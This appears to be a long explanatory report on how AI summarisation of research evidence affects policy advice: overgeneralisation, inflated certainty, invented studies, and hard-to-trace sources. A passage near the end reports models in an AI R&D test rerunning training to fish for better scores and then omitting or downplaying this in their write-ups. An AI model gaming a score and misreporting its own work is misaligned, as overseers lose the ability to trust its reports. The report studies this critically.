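# Overtrust and loss of skill when AI summarises evidence for decision-makers

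## How research findings become advice, and where AI enters

Governments, development agencies and health bodies rarely base a policy on one study. They look for an *evidence synthesis*, which combines the findings of many studies or evaluations to answer one question. Specialists have long made these by hand, and *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026) cites an estimate that an average review takes about 67 weeks. Since 2023, the people who make and use syntheses have given parts of the work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This saves time, but it has raised a worry that people will accept AI-made syntheses without checking them, lose the skill to check them, and make worse decisions.

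Much of the evidence comes from *programme evaluations*, studies of whether, how and for whom a policy or programme worked. An evaluation may be a randomised trial in forty schools or a large consulting job. GPPi's *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Why Do Evaluations Still Look the Same?* (2026), a commentary from a Berlin think tank, estimates that a typical global evaluation for a UN agency involves more than 100 interviews and costs €100,000 to €150,000.

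A *systematic review* follows a stated protocol for finding, selecting, appraising and combining studies. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes the best-known ones in health, and the Campbell Collaboration does the same for social policy. A *rapid evidence review* cuts some steps to meet a policy deadline. Often one person selects the studies, whereas a full review would use two. A lone screener wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, according to *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025).

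### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether to fund a tutoring programme in every school in the country.

Reviewers cannot search for that question as it stands, so they begin by *framing* it, which means fixing a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They must decide which pupils to include, whether volunteers count as tutors, whether the alternative is ordinary lessons or smaller classes, and whether test scores matter after one term or after two years. Each decision changes which studies count as evidence. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, illustrate this with a review of whether continuing antidepressants after recovery prevents relapse. One article may be included and another on the same topic excluded because it has the wrong comparison group or follow-up period. A language model can draft such criteria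 in seconds, but Xie and colleagues found that the drafts can differ significantly from those experts write.

The *search* comes next. *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) describes how reviewers try out terms, build a full strategy, have a colleague review it and then adapt it to each database's syntax and subject headings. Judgement here means knowing that some countries call tutoring "catch-up lessons" and that many evaluations are on ministry websites. AI systems now write and run search queries, but many cannot access subscription databases. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, a librarian warned that these systems give a false sense of having searched everything.

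*Screening* takes a long time. Two people independently read titles and abstracts, then the full text of the remaining records, and decide questions such as whether a homework club counts as tutoring. The reviews that Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025) examined in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* averaged 5,772 records each. Some older machine-learning tools list the records most likely to be relevant first and leave the decision to the reviewer. Others automatically exclude records they rate as irrelevant. Language models can also decide which records to include, without needing a large set of training examples for the task. The developers of one AI-assisted method report in *Improving Evidence Synthesis with Artificial Intelligence* that it had a sensitivity of 97.2%, meaning it kept about 97 of every 100 relevant records.

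In *data extraction*, the reviewers copy sample sizes, outcomes and results into a common table. A tutoring trial may report twelve test scores, and someone has to choose the one that matches the question. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) report in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that around 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, mostly minor ones. The AI-assisted method with the 97.2% sensitivity extracted data with about 97% accuracy, better than the human reviewers in the same tests.

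Then the reviewers *appraise* each study's quality. They check, for example, whether pupils were randomly chosen to get a tutor and whether the weakest pupils dropped out before the final test. Standard questionnaires guide these judgements, and some AI systems now fill them in.

To *combine* the results, reviewers usually take a weighted average, a calculation known as meta-analysis. In the common "random-effects" version the pooled effect is

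$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the effect in study $i$, $v_i$ is the sampling variance of that effect (large for small studies), and $\tau^2$ measures how much the true effect varies from study to study. The arithmetic is routine. Deciding whether a trial of daily one-to-one lessons and a trial of weekly group sessions belong in the same average is a matter of judgement. A comparison of six tools in *meta-pipe* (2026) shows all six using AI for at least some data extraction, while only three pool results at all, two of them with the ordinary statistical language R.

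Some systems now run the whole sequence up to this point. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) asked their system, in one sentence, whether persuasive messages from language models work better than messages from people. The system retrieved 28 records, kept eight studies and returned a pooled effect of 0.143 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. A human team had earlier obtained 0.020 from seven studies, five of which the system also included. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because the gap falls within a tolerance of 0.20 that earlier researchers had used for reanalyses. But that tolerance is larger than either effect, and the human estimate lies outside the system's confidence interval. Part of the gap arose because one of the system's three extra studies appeared after the human search had ended.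 Another of the three was irrelevant. If the question had been about tutoring, a ministry could have read the human result as almost no effect and the system's result as a small gain.

*Interpretation* starts with how far to believe the pooled number. Many reviewers use a scheme called GRADE, which sorts the certainty of evidence into four grades:

- High: the reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
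- Moderate: the true effect is probably close, but it could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Randomised trials start with a high grade and observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then lower the grade for bias in the studies, disagreement between them, imprecise results, signs that unfavourable results went unpublished, or a poor match between the studies and the question. They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large. If the tutoring trials disagree and mostly come from countries with much smaller classes, the grade may fall from high to low.

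The *recommendation* also depends on matters that no trial covers, such as what the programme costs, whether the country has enough tutors and what else the money could buy. A language model can draft this too. Flemyng and colleagues, who speak for Cochrane, Campbell and two other review organisations, say that authors must declare certain uses of AI, including for certainty ratings and text on the implications for decisions. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026) describe AI as promising for procedural work such as screening, but say that turning evidence into recommendations needs contextual understanding and methodological expertise.

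### Three people in the chain

The *reviewer*, or in a programme setting the *evaluator*, makes the synthesis. An *analyst* in the ministry reads it, perhaps along with several other syntheses, and writes a two-page brief. The *decision-maker*, a minister or a senior official, acts on the brief.

Reviewers, analysts and decision-makers can each trust an AI system too much, and each group has different skills to lose. Reviewers know how to build a search and spot a flawed trial. Analysts know how to tell a strong review from a weak one and how to summarise a review without overstating its certainty. Decision-makers need less technical skill, but they have to know what to ask and when to send a brief back.

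AI also blurs the roles. An analyst can type a question into a tool such as Elicit and get a summary with sources, without any reviewer. The OECD's *AI in policy evaluation* foresees researchers who once wrote a few reviews from scratch checking and building on dozens of AI-generated ones. That would turn reviewers into checkers, who start at a disadvantage. *Quality first*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes a "significant" gap in information between the people who do AI-assisted work and the managers who check it.

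### Terms for what can go wrong

*Overtrust* is the attitude of having more confidence in a system than its reliability warrants. An analyst who believes that a summarising tool never invents a study overtrusts it. *Overreliance* is a behaviour, such as copying a wrong effect size from the tool into a brief. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, because people also rely on systems to save time or effort. An analyst who doubts a summary may still use it if the minister's meeting is an hour away.

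*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. An example is a reviewer who excludes a tutoring trial without opening it because a tool marked it as irrelevant.

*Deskilling* means losing an ability through lack of practice once a system does the task, as when an evaluator who has accepted automated quality ratings for three years can no longer produce a sound rating herself. *Never-skilling* means never acquiring the ability, and would describe a trainee who joined in 2025 and has never read a trial in full. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that some deskilling is harmless, such as people getting slower at mental arithmetic because they use calculators, which are reliable and do one narrow job. They worry more about language models, which make mistakes and affect reasoning and judgement in general.

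*Opacity* means that a reader cannot reconstruct how a synthesis was reached. An AI summary is opaque, for example, if it omits the largest tutoring trial and nobody can find out why. *Interpretive authority* is the recognised standing to say what findings mean and what follows from them. A chief analyst has it when colleagues accept her judgement that tutoring "works for maths, and we don't know about reading". The evaluation scholar Steve Jacob has asked whether AI will shift this authority elsewhere.

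### How far AI use has spread

AI came late to the most formal reviews. Scotti and colleagues examined 2,271 syntheses from Cochrane, Campbell and the journal *Environmental Evidence*. None from 2017 reported using machine learning, compared with 26 of 214 (12.1%) from 2024, and across the whole period nearly all the reported use was in screening. Another 79 reviews from 2024 were produced with software that has optional AI features, with no mention of whether these were switched on, so the true share that year could be anywhere from an eighth to a half. Reviews take so long that many of these began before current models existed. In November 2025, Flemyng and colleagues explicitly permitted authors to use AI, provided they can show that it does not compromise rigour and accept responsibility for the result.

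Organisations that write reviews to order may use AI more than others do. At one of them, 27 of 39 commissioned reviews (69%) involved AI or machine learning, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency*.

Policy researchers and analysts now commonly use AI. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American professional body, surveyed its members and others in April and May 2026. According to its *2026 AI Survey* (2026), 84% of the 322 respondents had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and about two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly. These figures may be high because people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) adds that only 19% had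 used AI built specially for research, 80% had taught themselves, and one in five felt very confident of using AI well. Although most respondents used AI, four in five named accuracy or reliability as a barrier to wider use.

It is harder to tell how many evaluation offices use AI. The OECD wrote in September 2025 that AI use in government policy evaluation "remains limited". Three months later, *Using AI in Evaluation* (Salihu, Nafizah and Jibril, 2025) reported on interviews with evaluators, conducted for the British research funder UKRI. It found that practice was ahead of the published evidence in some areas, especially the synthesis of interviews and other qualitative material.

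There are many individual examples. The OECD's *AI for development evaluation* (2025) reports that Finland's foreign ministry has an AI-assisted platform, OpenEval, for finding evaluation evidence, and that a UN office has built a tool to map and summarise evaluations. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *AI in Action* outlines a project in which World Bank evaluators sorted more than 1,000 project documents with a language model and compared the results with human labels. Itad's *AI's role in evaluation* (2026) describes how the consultancy used Microsoft's Copilot to extract and synthesise data from hundreds of grant proposals but left interpretation to its staff. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* likewise discloses that models coded and labelled data, and states that all judgements and conclusions are the team's own.

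All these figures cover people who produce evidence syntheses or use them to brief others, so they don't measure how many ministers and senior officials question a chatbot directly.

Testing has lagged behind use. Of the 222 studies of AI tools that Harasgama collected up to early 2025, nine measured the screening work saved and one was a randomised trial. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a larger test that Cochrane has since begun. It uses a design from drug research that compares several tools with a shared control group and lets the organisers add or drop tools as results come in.

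### The chain of claims

The worry about overtrust and lost skill is really a series of claims:

1. AI summaries alter what studies found, for example by *overgeneralisation*, stating a finding more broadly than the study supports.
2. Readers cannot trace how the summary came about.
3. They accept its errors.
4. The human check that organisations count on does not catch those errors.
5. Reviewers and analysts lose the skill to interpret evidence, and newcomers never gain it.
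6. Interpretive authority passes from people with that skill to the system, or to whoever sets it up.
7. Decisions get worse.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. If human checking works, errors in the summaries do little damage. Skill could fade even if every summary were accurate, but the loss would then do harm only when a tool failed or handled a question badly. "Worse" also depends on what the AI synthesis is compared with. For the tutoring question, the alternative might be a careful human review, a human review that arrives after the budget vote, or no review at all.

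## How AI summaries change what the evidence says

Every summary leaves things out, and a minister who wanted all the details would read the trial itself. The worry about AI summaries is that they drop or alter the details on which a decision depends. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a report on a tutoring trial contains these four sentences:

> After one term, nine-year-olds in 40 rural schools who had small-group tutoring scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths than those who had none (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.28). The extra teaching time may explain the gain. One in five tutored pupils missed the final test. In reading, the tutored pupils scored slightly lower.

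A language model turns them into this:

> Small-group tutoring improves maths results by giving pupils more teaching time. It also benefits reading. A follow-up trial in 60 city schools confirmed these gains, and schools should adopt the programme.

The trial's first sentence is about nine-year-olds in 40 rural schools over one term, but the summary is about tutoring in general. A ministry reading only the summary could not tell that the trial included no teenagers and no city schools. The summary's last clause broadens the claim again by turning a result into a recommendation that the researchers never made.

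The second sentence replaces "may explain" with "by giving pupils more teaching time", so a guess about the cause now reads as a finding. That matters if the ministry is choosing between tutoring and a cheaper way to add teaching hours, such as a longer school day.

The summary leaves out the third sentence. If the weakest tutored pupils were the ones who missed the test, the tutored group's average looks better than it should, and the true effect might be zero. The summary also leaves out the confidence interval, which nearly reached zero. Omissions like these are hard to catch because checking each statement in the summary against the trial will not reveal them.

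In the fourth sentence, a small loss in reading has become a benefit. The follow-up trial does not exist. A language model can invent a plausible study, including authors and a journal, as easily as it produces any other sentence.

### Broader scope

Researchers have studied the first of these changes most closely. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts drawn equally from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were summaries of full clinical articles.

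They counted a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of the following:

- A generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". Their example is "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and a summary changed this to "does not significantly increase".
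- A recommendation. One abstract mentioned implications for government communicators, and the summary advised them to consider more formal designs.

Two people coded the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from a model, recoded 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

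| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee calculated this range by subtracting the 20 abstracts that already generalised from the number of summaries that did, which was 46 for DeepSeek and 93 for LLaMA. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries generalised, twice as many as the abstracts, and a larger sample might have shown a difference.

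Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

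The human summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts, did not generalise significantly more than the medical articles they covered. For AI summaries of the same 100 articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference is smaller in percentages than in odds. If 30% of the human summaries generalised, for example, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice as many. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts, and the human writers were unusually careful. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that others, such as university press officers, might exaggerate more.

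In the online essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this coding detects changes in wording, not errors. "Tutoring improves maths" counts as an overgeneralisation of the invented trial even if fifty other trials support it. Grawitch adds that abstracts in leading medical journals are exceptionally cautious, and that people expect a summary to do some interpreting. The study's data partly support this, since only 20 of the medical abstracts generalised, compared with 88 of the 100 general science abstracts. Some of the gap between models and abstracts therefore reflects the style of medical journals.

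The objection has less force for policy work. An official who wants to know whether a result applies at home needs to know who took part, where and for how long. A generic claim leaves out those details, even if it is true.

Newer models have since replaced all ten, and there is less evidence on them. Grawitch tried the same prompts on one article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the effect, but calls this an anecdotal check. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and asked how widely each conclusion applied. Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave the narrowest ratings, laypeople gave broader ones, and both models gave the broadest.

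They also asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time. Among the people, 6% chose it and most preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people. These are ratings and preferences, so they show that ChatGPT-5 leans towards overgeneralising, but not how often it does so when summarising a real study.

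### Lost certainty

In one of its answers to Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 wrote that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most models tend to increase the certainty of scientific and medical text when they rewrite it. In scientific text, most of the change came with the first rewrite, while in medical text it built up over repeated rewrites. This is a concern if people use a model at each step as evidence passes from a trial to a review, then to an analyst's brief and then to a minister's speaking notes.

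People do this too. The same paper cites earlier work in which the media made around 30% of scientific findings sound more certain.

One possible cause is training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models learn to leave out hedges because the people who rate their answers during training prefer confident ones.

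Some of the overconfidence may arise because many articles are behind paywalls, and a model that cannot get the full text may work from the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open model from OpenAI to assess about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious section. In the social science and humanities journals, there was little difference. A model that reads only abstracts may therefore be overconfident about a drug or a crop, and less so about tutoring. The study relied on a single model as judge and did not test any summaries, so this risk is plausible but has not been measured.

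Systematic reviews grade the certainty of their evidence, and an analyst might ask a model for that grade. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by asking them to label the support for clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The median model was right 22.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Showing the models eight graded examples first did not help. Six of the 22 gave no usable grades without such examples.

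Tayebi Arasteh then examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a sentence. A simple statistical classifier, trained to predict the grade from those numbers, was right about 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence strength that their output does not reflect.

The classifier had mostly learned which vocabulary tends to go with which grade, so its results are weak evidence of hidden knowledge in the language model. Always answering "low" would have been right for 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims (48.5%), slightly more often than the classifier. The classifier did separate stronger from weaker claims better than chance, scoring 72 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But a program that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, with no language model, scored 79. When Tayebi Arasteh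 trained the classifier on two grading schemes and tested it on a third, its score fell to 52.

The models' stated grades were poor, but the models saw only one sentence per claim, not the study behind it. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, whose grades came from an automated score for risk of bias. Even an expert would struggle to grade a trial from one sentence about its result. The test also included no leading closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An office that runs a small open model on its own computers has good reason to ignore the grades that model gives to bare claims. The test doesn't show how well the best models grade evidence when they have the full studies.

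### Wrong direction

When a finding is surprising, a model might replace it with what most people would expect. In one famous study, more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) compiled 40 published policy findings and classified each as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models answered a question about each finding ten times under each of five kinds of prompt, giving 8,000 answers. The models had no studies to read, much like a chatbot when an analyst asks about a policy without attaching a document.

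The results don't support Yanjie He's claim that intuitiveness was the dominant factor in whether the models were right. On the harder questions, where the options were "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change", the models got 68.2% right for obvious findings and 69% for counter-intuitive ones. They got 98.7% right on the yes-or-no questions, but 13 of those 14 questions concerned counter-intuitive findings and none concerned an obvious one, so they can't be used to compare the two.

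The paper's evidence for dominance is that about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy lay between individual findings. This means some findings were much harder than others, but it doesn't show why. It is also unclear which findings count as counter-intuitive, since the three people who checked the classification agreed only modestly (kappa 0.32).

On the harder questions, telling the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings, but by only 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. This comparison is based on 13 obvious and eight counter-intuitive findings.

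Accuracy depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of the harder questions right, and 94.5% of those about counter-intuitive findings. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.7% and 64.8%, and the older GPT-4.1 got 51.7% and 43.2%. When a policy had increased something and a model got it wrong, the answer was "decrease" 72% of the time. In a brief, that error could reverse the advice.

The wording of the request also affected accuracy. When a prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, accuracy on the harder questions fell to 34.2%, compared with 72% for a plain question. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53.3%. An analyst who writes "most experts doubt that tutoring works" into a question may get that opinion back as a finding.

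Attaching the document should help, but a model may still draw on what it learned in training. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on classifying cancer trials. All three were 96 to 97% accurate with the normal input, but GPT-5.2 still reached 82% and Gemini 88% with only the title. Some titles may give the answer away, but the models may also have remembered the trials. Memory helps with a famous trial but not with an unpublished evaluation of a district tutoring scheme, so accuracy on well-known studies may overstate how well a model reads an obscure one.

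### Where AI matches experts

In other tests, AI performed about as well as specialists. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) used 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in women. The evidence on this question conflicts. Four models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper, covering its methods, its reliability and how far it met a list of criteria for causation. Three experts per paper answered the questions that needed specialist knowledge.

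The researchers then checked whether adding a model's answers to the experts' lowered agreement. Adding answers from GPT-5 or the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano did not, so they call these two models indistinguishable from experts. Two Gemini 2.5 models were significantly more lenient and often marked a criterion for causation as met when the experts had not.

The test was fairly forgiving. Three experts and one model make six pairs of answers to compare, and three of those don't involve the model, which dilutes any disagreement it causes. The researchers also found that the models were weakest at judging a study's methods and at spotting contradictions within a paper. These skills would lead a reviewer to ask about the pupils who missed the final test.

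*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a similar result for summaries. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 each summarised an expert consensus on knee rehabilitation in up to 300 words, and their summaries did not differ significantly from those of human experts. A consensus document is probably easier to summarise than a trial, because experts have already agreed on what the evidence means.

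These good results are compatible with the overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee found, because the tasks differ. A model told to "summarise this study" can omit the sample, the setting or the limitations, which is hard to do when filling in a questionnaire with a question about each. An organisation could reduce such omissions by having the model fill in a fixed form for each study and writing the summary from the form.

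### What newer models have and have not fixed

Newer models invent fewer sources when they are given the text. Fabrications were rare in the breast cancer test, where each model received the full paper, and rarer in the larger models than in the small ones. More open-ended work is riskier. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on drafting updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma. The GPT draft included 12 studies that do not exist and gave the wrong data for a study 15 times. The researchers counted 62 errors in the GPT draft and 36 in the Gemini draft.

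GPT-5.2 scored better than GPT-4.1, which suggests that the best models now also make fewer errors of direction, but Claude Opus 4.6, another recent model, scored badly.

The handling of scope and certainty has improved less clearly. Both drafts of the lymphoma guideline described modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini's draft often treated early results as enough to set the standard of care. This fits ChatGPT-5's tendency to choose unhedged wording and the rise in certainty that *From 'May' to 'Is'* found in most models.

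Omission may be the most stubborn problem, because a model can leave out something important without writing anything false. The clearest recent case comes from outside evidence synthesis. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new way of training AI and write up the results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 made little or no real progress. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out entirely. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already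 known or both. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding an existing human method, which it did not credit.

This was a single task, in which the models reported on their own work and were trying to get a high score. A model that summarises someone else's tutoring trial has less incentive to overstate the result. But a system that carries out a whole review, as AutoSynthesis does, also reports on its own work. If it tried several ways of selecting or combining the studies and presented only the last, the pooled effect could mislead even if every sentence of the report were accurate.

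## Why an automated synthesis is hard to trace

A reader who suspects that a synthesis has left something out needs a way to check how it was produced. Systematic reviewers make this possible by publishing a protocol before they start, logging the date and exact query of every database search, and listing the studies they read in full and then excluded, with a reason for each. If an official wonders why a tutoring review omits the largest trial, she can look in the exclusion list and may find "wrong comparison group". If the trial isn't there, she can rerun the logged searches to see whether they find it.

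This record has gaps. The exclusion list usually counts, but does not name, the studies that reviewers rejected on title and abstract alone. Two reviewers may argue for an hour about whether the tutoring trials disagree enough to lower the certainty grade from moderate to low, then publish the grade with one line of explanation. An analyst who condenses the review into a two-page brief may keep no record of what she cut. Experts also judge the same material differently. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts who checked whether claims were true agreed only moderately (alpha 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

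A reader of an AI synthesis may not be able to tell how the model works internally, how the system selected its sources, what workflow people built around it, or whether the same request would give the same answer later.

### The model's internal workings

A language model calculates each word of its answer from billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can't yet reliably work out from those numbers why a model called the evidence for tutoring, for example, "strong" rather than "mixed". *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes two further barriers. Developers do not usually publish full details of the training text, and every chat starts with instructions that the user did not write.

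A reader can't tell whether a sentence about a trial comes from the attached report or from the model's memory. Some models classified cancer trials from the title alone, and they may have used memory to do so.

For evidence work, the model's internals are probably the least important of the four. Nobody can look inside a reviewer's head either, but readers can trace a conventional review because the reviewers recorded their steps, and an AI system can record its steps too. However, a reader can ask a reviewer to explain and defend a judgement, whereas a model's explanation is newly generated text that may not match the calculation behind the original answer.

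### The selection of sources

Many academic search tools now run two searches at once. A keyword search looks for particular words, combined with AND, OR and NOT. A semantic search converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input* (2026) that products such as Web of Science show users the keyword query but almost nothing about the semantic one.

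Tay saw the hidden part of one system and found that it searched with passages it had written itself. If a user asks whether Google Scholar is enough for a systematic review, such a system may first write a passage answering that it isn't, then look for similar documents. Tay argues that this isn't necessarily a problem, because an invented passage resembles a research paper more than a short question does and so can produce better matches even if it is partly false.

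For the tutoring question, the passage might state that tutoring raises maths scores. Trials that found no effect would probably still match, because they share much of its vocabulary, but they might rank lower. A reader can't check this without seeing the passage, whereas a conventional search log contains the full query.

Missing studies are even harder to notice. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which Tay maintains, summarises comparisons between the AI research tool Elicit and the searches behind completed reviews. A larger share of Elicit's results was relevant, but it missed more of the relevant studies. An analyst who uses Elicit sees a list of good matches, with nothing to indicate which studies are missing.

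Ordinary web search has a similar problem. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. They found that 29.8% of the websites cited in these summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Those websites were slightly more credible on average than the cited ones that did appear, but a user could not have worked out the selection from the results page.

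Vendors of academic AI search tools are slowly disclosing more. In *The Return of the Hit Count in academic AI search* (2026), Tay leaves open whether these tools could ever do more than supplement a conventional search, even with full disclosure.

### The workflow

The output also depends on what people do before and after the model runs. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) lists the model version, prompts, randomness settings, how software splits long documents, the threshold for including a study and how people settle disagreements. Any of these can change a synthesis without leaving a trace in the text. If one analyst asks a model to "set out the case for tutoring" and another asks it to "summarise the evidence on tutoring", the two summaries may look equally neutral. Readers also can't tell whether an editor later deleted a "probably" or, where authors don't declare it, whether anyone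 used AI at all.

Readers can trace how a conventional review was done through its protocol and a note of every departure from it. An organisation that writes its own prompts can keep the same kind of record for an automated synthesis. One that buys a finished product has less control, because the vendor may keep the prompts secret.

### Change over time

The same request can give a different answer later for three reasons. Models usually generate text partly at random. Providers update the models on their servers, sometimes without users noticing. The websites and databases that a system searches also change.

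Most of the evidence concerns randomness, because researchers have repeated requests within a short time. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave the same cybersecurity prompt ten times to Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations. They compared each pair of reports using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two together:

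$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The median similarity between reports was 0.12 for the organisations, products and other things they named, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. The median report cited 79 addresses, so two typical reports had only one or two in common. New names still appeared in the tenth report, so merging all ten would not have given a complete list.

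Pykälä and Kaski tested only one system on one very open question. They did not test whether the reports reached different conclusions, and different web pages can contain the same information.

AI literature searches also vary from run to run. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four widely available tools over 16 runs. Requests in ordinary language often produced too few records and little overlap with a librarian's search. Translating the request into a keyword query helped, but repeated runs still returned different sets of studies, even if every record in them was correct.

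Unstable sources do less harm if the conclusions stay the same. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), two AI agents each reproduced the results of 20 social science papers three times. The overall conclusions were stable, but 25 to 32% of the individual estimates differed between runs by more than half the width of the original paper's 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors). In the invented tutoring trial, a shift of that size could reduce the effect from 0.15 to 0.02.

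Yes-or-no conclusions can also change from one run to the next. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents judged whether samples of data showed that financial returns were predictable. With the three better models, two runs on the same sample disagreed 12 to 20% of the time. The open model Qwen3-32B was less consistent. When the data contained a weak effect, its three runs all agreed on only 15% of the samples.

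Conventional reviews also go out of date, but when the search is repeated a year later, the dated log shows which studies are new. When someone repeats a question to an AI system and gets a different answer, they often can't tell whether the evidence, the model or chance is responsible. An organisation can rule out unannounced updates by downloading an open-weight model and keeping that version, but few researchers do so. In the papers on automating reviews for which Zabaleta and Lin could identify the models, 84.1% used only proprietary models and 4.9% used only open ones.

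### What a citation can show

The links that many AI research tools attach to their claims can be wrong, even though they seem to make the claims easy to check. In the worst case, the source does not exist. With current systems, a more common problem is that the source exists but doesn't support the claim.

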